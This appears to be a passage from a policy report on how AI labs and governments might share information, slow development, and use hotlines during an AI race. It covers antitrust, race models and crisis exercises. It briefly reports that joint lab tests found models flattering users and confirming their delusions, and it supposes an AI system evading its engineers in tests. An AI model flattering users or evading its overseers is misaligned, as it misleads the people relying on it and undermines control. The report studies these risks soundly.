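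*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* also describes the sharing as voluntary, so a member can ignore a competitor's question. The companies' experts and lawyers spent about a year defining what the agreement would cover. Its full text is not public. In *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online commenter who looked into the agreement could not tell how, or whether, anyone would enforce it. The commenter also thought a lab's lawyers might let it share sensitive safety research with other labs even if they would not let it publish that research. In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer legal protection for companies that share information.

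### Testing each other's models

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic simultaneously published the results of tests on each other's public models. The tests used simulated scenarios to check whether the models would cooperate with misuse, flatter users, commit sabotage or try to preserve themselves. Neither company found a seriously misaligned model, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with dangerous requests, such as how to make drugs. Anthropic's models were more cautious but regularly flattered users, sometimes even confirming their delusions.

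Each company had given the other temporary access with some safety filters relaxed. Anthropic soon revoked the access in a dispute over its terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. It is unclear whether the two companies have repeated the exercise.

The experiment shows that competitors can let each other look for embarrassing faults and publish what they find. But the labs tested how public models behaved, whereas checking a rumour about a breakthrough would require testing how capable an unreleased model was. A lab would be much less willing to open that model to a competitor, and even if it agreed to a test, it could present a weaker model instead.

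### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's Charter, first published in April 2018 (Willison, 2026), went further than either of these arrangements. It addressed the danger of a race in the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the valuable work people do. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project", according to the text in ETO AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

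The promise may no longer be in force. OpenAI published new principles in April 2026 that leave it out, and Euronews (2026) concluded that the company would no longer step aside. Earlier, the campaign group Not For Private Gain had listed the promise, along with the rest of the Charter, among the commitments that survived OpenAI's corporate restructuring. OpenAI does not appear to have explained how the new principles relate to the Charter.

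Even in full force, the clause would have required OpenAI to judge how close a competitor was, possibly without the information to do so. A competitor that wanted OpenAI out of the way could have exaggerated its progress, while a real leader might have stayed quiet because it did not want OpenAI's help. The clause also left OpenAI to decide who counted as safety-conscious.

### Slowing down together

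On Saturday 12 September 2026, the heads of the main American labs came close to making a joint public promise. Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m., and within nine hours Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed slower development. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, doubted whether they agreed on what "slow" meant.

Such a promise would make rumours more dangerous, because each lab would have to keep judging whether the others were honouring it. Even a small error rate adds up when many labs are watching each other. As an invented example, suppose six labs agree to slow down as long as the others do, and each has a 2% chance per year of wrongly concluding that a particular competitor has cheated. With each lab watching five others, there are 30 chances for a mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the probability of at least one in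 a year is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. If calls and evaluators cleared up nine in ten of these false alarms, the probability would fall to about 6%.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, doubts that companies are good at acting on ambiguous evidence about what their competitors are doing. Under his preferred plan, which avoids some of this problem, one lab stops capability research on its own terms, moves the staff to safety and product work, and resumes training if nobody follows. The lab does not have to negotiate a common definition of a pause first, but it would still have to judge whether the others had really followed. If it wrongly decided they had not, it would restart the race.

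### Competition law

US law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering their benefits, and judge others by weighing the harm to competition against the gains. A court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to limit output or as a common safety standard, and the labs could not be sure which.

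A 1978 Supreme Court decision makes it risky for labs to defend a joint slowdown on safety grounds. A society of professional engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Labs that defended a slowdown by saying a race produces unsafe AI would be making a similar argument, although they could try to distinguish a limited testing standard from a general agreement to compete less. Before the September endorsements, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the kind of coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised.

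Four subscribers to AI services filed the first lawsuit on 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this makes paid subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is the public exchange of 12 September, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down. Endorsing an essay is thin evidence of a deal, but a private call between chief scientists, followed by two delayed releases, would be stronger evidence.

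A factual answer to a rumour is easier to defend than a promise about the future. The ratings below are rough judgements about US law.

| What one lab tells another | Main legal problem |
|---|---|
| "People still choose our experiments" | Low competition risk; possible fraud claim if it is false and misleads investors |
| "Our next model comes out in March" | Serious competition risk, because it helps the labs coordinate releases |
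| "We will slow down if you do" | Greatest competition risk |
| "Here are our training records" | Loss of trade secrets; export controls if the recipient is foreign |

### Investors and secrets

Duties to investors could make a denial more credible. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), shareholders sued a company that had publicly denied merger talks while they were under way. The Supreme Court held that such a denial can break securities law if the truth would have mattered to investors. A listed company that publicly denied a real breakthrough would run a similar risk, so rivals would have more reason to believe its public denial than the same words on a private call.

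The same case lets a company with no duty to disclose say "no comment", and most lawyers would recommend it. If companies always gave this answer, a competitor would learn nothing from it. If a lab privately confirmed a breakthrough, anyone who traded shares on the news could be breaking insider-trading rules.

Directors also have to justify giving away an advantage. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which allows its board to weigh a public purpose against profit, but its investors would still want to know why it had told a competitor about its best research. The lab could limit the damage by answering agreed questions under a confidentiality contract. But once the competitor knew that a method worked, it could start looking for that method on its own.

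### Exemptions and talks under government supervision

Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the labs did not need to wait for one. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, largely supports Altman's view in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. He thinks the companies have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests, because several existing legal routes offer some protection. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked several contributors in November whether the current rules can already distinguish real safety cooperation from a cartel.

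Politicians have been suspicious of the request. Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration dismissed the companies' bid for a broad exemption as "moat-digging", a way to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also calls the request a ruse, but proposes a structure for safety talks in the meantime.

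These objections apply much more strongly to letting labs slow down together than to letting them answer a rumour. In 2015 Congress passed a narrow antitrust exemption for companies that exchange information about cyber threats. A similar one for AI could cover factual answers about dangerous capabilities and exclude prices, customers and release dates. If the labs also had to keep a record of their calls for the competition authorities, they would find it hard to use those calls to run a cartel in secret.

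The government could also host the talks. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an AI accord, which the White House published on 29 September. The accord's commitments are voluntary, though Amodei says it encourages steps similar to embedded evaluators. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. An administration with those priorities might support calls that calm a false alarm but refuse to support a slowdown.

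### American and Chinese labs

American companies cannot use a channel among themselves to check a rumour about a Chinese lab, and such a rumour could undo an American slowdown. Amodei writes that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. If the American companies believed that a Chinese lab had caught up, they would lose their reason to wait for each other.

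All six members of the Frontier Model Forum are American. Three of them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed in April 2026 to use the forum to share ways of detecting Chinese competitors' attempts to copy their models, according to the business commentary *Frontier Model Forum*, which cites Bloomberg.

The technique at issue is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026 the US government accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using it to build competing models.

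The dispute makes a US–Chinese version of the 2025 cross-evaluation very unlikely, because a tester needs what a distiller wants, which is the model's answers, preferably with some safeguards relaxed. If the two companies could find an evaluator they both trusted, it could run a small set of questions and release only the scores.

Export controls are another obstacle. US rules can treat giving controlled technical information to a foreign national as an export, even within the United States. Telling a competitor who chooses the experiments would probably be allowed, but sharing the training records that might prove it could require a licence. An American executive who phoned a Chinese competitor about an unreleased model would also have to explain the call to the US government, and the Chinese executive might need permission to take part.

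### What scientists can say

Track-two dialogues avoid some of these problems because the participants do not have to discuss any company's unreleased models. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior Chinese and Western researchers since October 2023. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This was more than two years before the heads of the American labs called for a slowdown.

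A scientist at such a meeting can say whether a newspaper's claim is technically plausible, how much computing power it would require and what evidence would be convincing. This helps a government whose own officials may not be able to make these judgements. But a professor in Beijing may know no more about DeepSeek's unreleased models than a competitor in San Francisco, and cannot promise what the Chinese government would do with a breakthrough.

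It is also hard for scientists to prove that they are independent of their governments. If a Chinese scientist denied a rumour during a crisis, American officials would wonder whether Chinese officials had supplied the answer, and Chinese officials would have similar doubts about an American with a security clearance. Friendship might help the scientists believe each other, but each would still have to convince officials at home who did not know the other scientist.

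Scientists can contribute more before a crisis. They could draft the short list of facts that each government's official would be allowed to confirm, such as whether people still choose the experiments and how long the system runs without help. In the hypothetical case, state A could then send its questions on the first day.

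## Would a working channel slow a race or speed it up?

State A might leave the restraint agreement even if it sends its questions on the first day, the official in state B replies within hours, and A believes everything the official says. Some true answers would give A good reason to leave.

### Four answers to A's question

In the original hypothetical case, A leaves if it puts the chance that B's lab has automated AI research above 9%, because it considers being left behind ten times as bad as losing the agreement. Two governments following this rule could read the same newspaper story and act differently. A nervous government that puts the chance at 30% would leave, while a calm one that puts it at 5% would stay. If neither hears from B, their decisions don't depend on whether the story is true.

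Suppose the report is false, and B's official explains that people still choose all of the lab's experiments. The nervous government then lowers its estimate almost to zero, so it stays, as the calm government was already going to do.

The newspaper report might instead be exaggerated. AI writes most of the lab's code, but people decide what to try next. A now knows that B has a real lead, though smaller than reported, and the ten-to-one ratio no longer applies. If A thinks living with this lead would be half as bad as losing the agreement, it should stay. If it would be twice as bad, A should leave, or use its two remaining days to ask for better terms, such as a limit on how much research B's lab hands over to AI.

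If the report is true, B might admit it and offer to stop using the system for research. A would then be unsure whether B will keep its promise. Leaving would destroy a working agreement if B meant to keep its word, and staying would put A far behind if B did not. These are the same two losses as in the original case, so A should leave if it sees more than a 9% chance that B will break the promise. B could make its offer easier to accept by sharing some of the lab's methods, which would leave A less far behind if B broke its word. If sharing them made a broken promise only twice as bad as losing the agreement, A could accept up to a 33% chance of one.

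B might also confirm the report and offer nothing. The nervous government then leaves, as it would have anyway. The calm government would have stayed if it had not received the truthful answer, which pushes it into a race.

| B's answer | Nervous A (would leave without contact) | Calm A (would stay without contact) |
|---|---|---|
| The report is false | Stays | Stays |
| It is exaggerated | Stays if the agreement is worth more than the lead costs | Leaves if the lead costs more |
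| It is true, and B offers restraint | Stays if it trusts the promise enough | Leaves if it does not |
| It is true, and B offers nothing | Leaves | Leaves |

An answer that governments believe can therefore keep a nervous one in the agreement, but it can affect a calm one only by making it leave. Suppose governments' estimates are accurate on average and every such story is either true or false. Faced with 100 stories, nervous governments would leave 100 times without a channel and at most 30 times with one. Calm governments would never leave without a channel and would leave at most five times with one. With a threshold as low as 9%, most governments that took a story seriously would be nervous, so on these numbers a working channel prevents many more departures than it causes.

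Contact could still help if B offers nothing. In a model from RAND, a state decides whether to accelerate by weighing the benefits of being first against risks such as losing control of the system. If B's engineers described how their system had evaded them in tests, A might race more carefully or try again for a deal. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding shared catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. But A would have to believe that B was not exaggerating the danger to slow A down.

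### When knowing more makes rivals less careful

The hypothetical case treats racing as a single decision. Racers also decide how many precautions to take, and accurate information about a rival can do harm when they make that decision.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each other team, where *e* stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so at *e* = 1 a team thinks a rival's success is as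 bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: no team knows any team's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows every team's. A fully honest channel between two labs would move them from the second to the third.

With two teams and full information, the leader's safety level, *s*, depends on the gap between the teams, Δ. To overtake the leader, the weaker team must cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which makes winning worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The weaker team therefore prefers to hold back as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader sets *s* at Δ/*e*, or chooses complete safety if the gap is large enough. At *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.8 ahead runs a 20% risk of disaster, while one that is 0.1 ahead runs a 90% risk.

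Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall chance of disaster. The figures below come from putting numbers into the formulas for two teams.

| *µ* | Enmity *e* | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 3 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

The teams are safest when they know nothing, but a channel cannot remove what a lab already knows about itself. In the other two situations, sharing usually raises the danger. The second row shows the exception, which requires both low enmity and a low *µ*, meaning cutting corners can make up for much of a gap in ability.

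At higher values of *µ*, secrecy is safer because a team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if it is weak. A reckless team then wins only if both teams are weak, which quickly becomes rare as *µ* rises. With full information, two strong teams will also take large risks if they are close in capability.

Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can also make it harder to build trust. The table gives some idea of the possible effect. If opening a channel revealed everything but also halved the enmity between the teams, the risk would fall from 50% to 30% at *µ* = 1.5. At *µ* = 3 it would rise only slightly, from 15% to 16%.

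The model assumes that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

e^(*m k*₁) / (e^(*m k*₁) + e^(*m k*₂))

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 60% chance of winning if *m* is 2 and a 98% chance if *m* is 20. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners buys little, so states take more precautions.

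This changes the result considerably. Public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is very decisive. In an example with *µ* = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, private knowledge becomes safer when *m* reaches about 6, where a lead of 0.2 gives a 77% chance of winning. In the model, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety to win. The second effect outweighs the first only in highly decisive races.

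Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War races. In the late 1950s the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting about Soviet production. By 1961 the Americans had learned that they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four. In the satellite race, by contrast, news of Soviet progress sped the Americans up. Eisenhower had not made speed a priority, but after Sputnik's launch in October 1957 showed publicly how far the Soviets had got, the Americans hurried to launch their own satellite within four months.

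The missile case supports openness less than it first appears to. The United States had built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, years after it learned the truth, so ignorance cannot explain the whole build-up. A hotline might not have corrected the mistake any sooner, because Khrushchev would have had to admit he was bluffing.

A race can also become more decisive over time. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work, and money and effort produced more predictable progress. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is safer early in a race and secrecy is safer near the end.

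This is a problem for a crisis channel because news of automated AI research suggests that the race is close to ending. Self-improving AI would also make a small lead more valuable, and so the race more decisive. B's most dangerous true answer could then be that it is only slightly ahead. If the news is false, however, B's answer may convince A that the race is less advanced than it feared. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can lead states to cut corners.

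### Why secrecy can break a restraint agreement

A and B have an agreement with each other, which neither model includes. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that have agreed to pace their development, but each learns of the other's internal progress only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it gains more from cheating.

Suppose a lab that cheats on an agreement gains 2 units a month until its rival finds out. The agreement then collapses, and the lab loses 1 unit a month from then on. If the lab values each month's results 5% less than those of the month before, it comes out ahead only if it can hide the cheating for at least eight months.

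For states with a restraint agreement, frequent small disclosures are probably safer than one large disclosure in a crisis. Monthly reports would reduce how long cheating could stay hidden and make a government less likely to discover suddenly that its rival was right behind it or just ahead.

### What players do in AI crises

To measure what a channel does, researchers would need to run the same simulated AI crisis with and without one. They have made this comparison in simple games, such as those in the Manchester and Barcelona experiments on promises, but the players were not in a race. Studies of AI races have varied other things.

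In the AI-race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players could see each other's moves but could not negotiate. A safe choice moved a player one step forward and an unsafe choice one and a half steps. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Among the 338 people analyzed, a rival's unsafe choice multiplied a player's odds of making one next by about 1.8, other things equal. Players were also more likely to switch to safe development after a rival had played safe.

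This fits the four versions of A's case, since reassuring news calmed players and alarming news spread the behaviour it described. But every pair could see everything, so the experiment cannot show whether hiding the moves would have made the race safer.

The research organisation RAND runs exercises in which officials and experts play the US president's senior security advisers. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario close to A's problem. The players first read intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted government support.

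Players had to judge whether the technical claims were true, and they disagreed about what to do even when they had read the same reports. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favoured speeding up American work or countering China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Players who expected a lasting benefit from being first wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant cutting short the government's usual procedures. Better information from China might have settled whether the claims were true without resolving this disagreement.

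Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025, *Infinite Potential*) ran a different scenario four times with 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US officials. In the scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the game, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading worldwide.

The players' plans depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they would treat it as an act of war and prepare to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help within hours to lock down networks, and they could not easily do both. A believable message from Beijing in the first turn could have changed the whole response. This supports a channel for incidents more strongly than one for breakthroughs.

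RAND's team had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, according to Girven. The variety is useful, but in these two scenarios everyone played on the American side, so nobody could answer, refuse to answer or lie on Beijing's behalf. The sessions also last two hours, which is long enough to learn what officials would want to know but not how they would behave after two nights without sleep.

In another game, Intelligence Rising, teams act against each other. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made an invasion of Taiwan more likely. This is only one session, but it illustrates that a rival will also judge a government by its actions, whatever its officials say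 over a hotline.

An exercise in Geneva on 18 February 2026 came closer to testing communication itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026) describes how diplomats, policy experts and technologists played the leaders of four fictional nuclear-armed countries in a crisis. Damage to undersea cables first cut internet and secure military links, and other failures followed.

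As the links failed, players could no longer tell deliberate deception from broken equipment. They tried social media and public speeches, but these created new doubts about what each side meant. Messages through diplomats or third parties were easier to trust but could take too long. The findings are preliminary, and the published account mentions no comparison group with working links. The organisers are also developing a new hotline, so they have a stake in the conclusion. The exercise is most relevant to AI in a case like the Los Angeles attack, where the incident itself might disable ordinary communications. It is less relevant to a case like a newspaper story about a lab, where phones would still work.

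### What can go wrong on the line

Each of the main failures inside a channel has a partial remedy.

| Failure | Design answer | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Written messages and a separate technical desk | A leader who means the threat |
| Stalling | Fixed reply times | A prompt but false answer |
| Forged voices or text | Authentication | A genuine sender who lies |
| Leaks | Few readers and a short list of questions | An official who wants to leak |
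| Leaders without technical advice | Specialists on the line | Specialists who disagree |
| False comfort | Agreed definitions, realistic tests and a yearly private review | A deliberate cheat |

Text is better than voice for threats because an adviser can delete a phrase before the message is sent. A separate technical desk would also let A ask about B's lab without using the line that carries leaders' ultimatums.

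A fixed timetable could limit stalling. B might have to acknowledge A's questions within an hour, answer the agreed ones within 12 hours and deal with any follow-up by the end of the second day, leaving A a full day to decide. B would have to answer each question "yes", "no" or "we do not know". The last option is necessary because B may not yet have heard from its own lab, but B should then also have to say when it will know.

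Impersonation is already a problem. The Institute for Security and Technology cites a call in which a Russian prankster convinced Andrzej Duda, then Poland's president, that he was the UN secretary-general. A caller with a convincing fake voice could do far more damage during an AI crisis, for example by admitting to a breakthrough that had not happened.

A digital signature offers better protection than a familiar voice. The sender's device uses a secret key to compute a code from the text, and the recipient's device checks the code with a matching public key. If anyone changes a single letter, the check fails. Signatures also make it harder for B to disown an embarrassing message by calling it fake, although B could still claim that someone stole its key.

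A leak could do harm before B has replied. If the press reported that A had asked whether B's lab had automated its research, readers might take the question as confirmation, and other labs might speed up. The two governments could limit how many people see the messages and agree in advance on a one-sentence statement that both would publish if the exchange became public.

Keeping the group small makes it harder to include people who understand the answer. Participants in the Los Angeles scenario noted that AI expertise is concentrated in private companies and that the government might need the labs' help. But the best-informed specialist on A's side may work for a lab that would profit if A left the agreement. A could keep two or three government specialists on the line and let them consult lab staff without letting lab staff make the decision.

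False comfort may be the hardest failure to notice, because the channel seems to be working. B could truthfully deny that it had "automated" research if one person still signed off on each week's experiments. The agreed questions therefore have to be narrower than whether research is automated. CNAS (2026) recommends putting the possible emergence of AGI on the agenda of AI talks with China and tracking key performance thresholds for advanced systems. These thresholds could give the two governments shared terms if they agree on how to measure them.

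Tests can also create false confidence. Chinese staff answered routine test calls on the defence link but did not discuss real crises. A more useful test would send an invented rumour about a lab and require an answer from the official who would handle a real one. A yearly private review, like the one the American and Soviet navies held, could then cover late replies and disputed definitions.

All of this depends on someone having permission to reply, as David Helvey, a former Pentagon official, stressed at the Geneva workshop.

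### CATALINK

CATALINK is a detailed attempt to design a new hotline for the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. It appeared in *Last Chance* (2020), a workshop report the Nautilus Institute produced with two other organisations, and the Institute for Security and Technology is now developing it. The system would supplement existing hotlines and serve as a last resort.

The design has three parts. The Puck is a simple, secure device for writing and reading messages. The Broker connects the Puck to the transmission network. The third part, the Resilient Omnifrequency Crisis Communications System, is a mesh network that would always be on. In a mesh, each point can pass on traffic for the others, so a message can travel around a broken link.

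If an AI incident disabled ordinary networks, A's leader could type a message into a Puck, and the Broker would pass it to the mesh. If one relay were down, the message would take another route to B's Puck. The designers want open-source technology, which lets every government inspect the system. Suspicious governments would probably prefer equipment they can examine or build themselves.

The multilateral design would also suit some AI incidents. Britain is outside the US–China channel, but it would have an incident like Puck if one of its tests caused damage in China. The design would still leave out a country with a strong AI lab but no nuclear weapons.

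CATALINK is less suited to a reported breakthrough. It connects leaders, who would need to ask their specialists what to write. It is also expensively built to keep working when cables and satellites are damaged, which would not make B answer. An AI version could send most messages over ordinary secure networks, give each side's technical desk a second terminal, and keep the mesh for incidents that spread through those networks.

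No nuclear-armed state appears to have adopted CATALINK. The European Leadership Network and the Institute for Security and Technology say the project is past the conceptual stage and ready for those states to evaluate, though in March 2026 the institute was still calling it a blueprint. Switzerland and Germany have agreed to fund it through 2027, but neither has nuclear weapons, so their leaders would not be the ones who have to use it.
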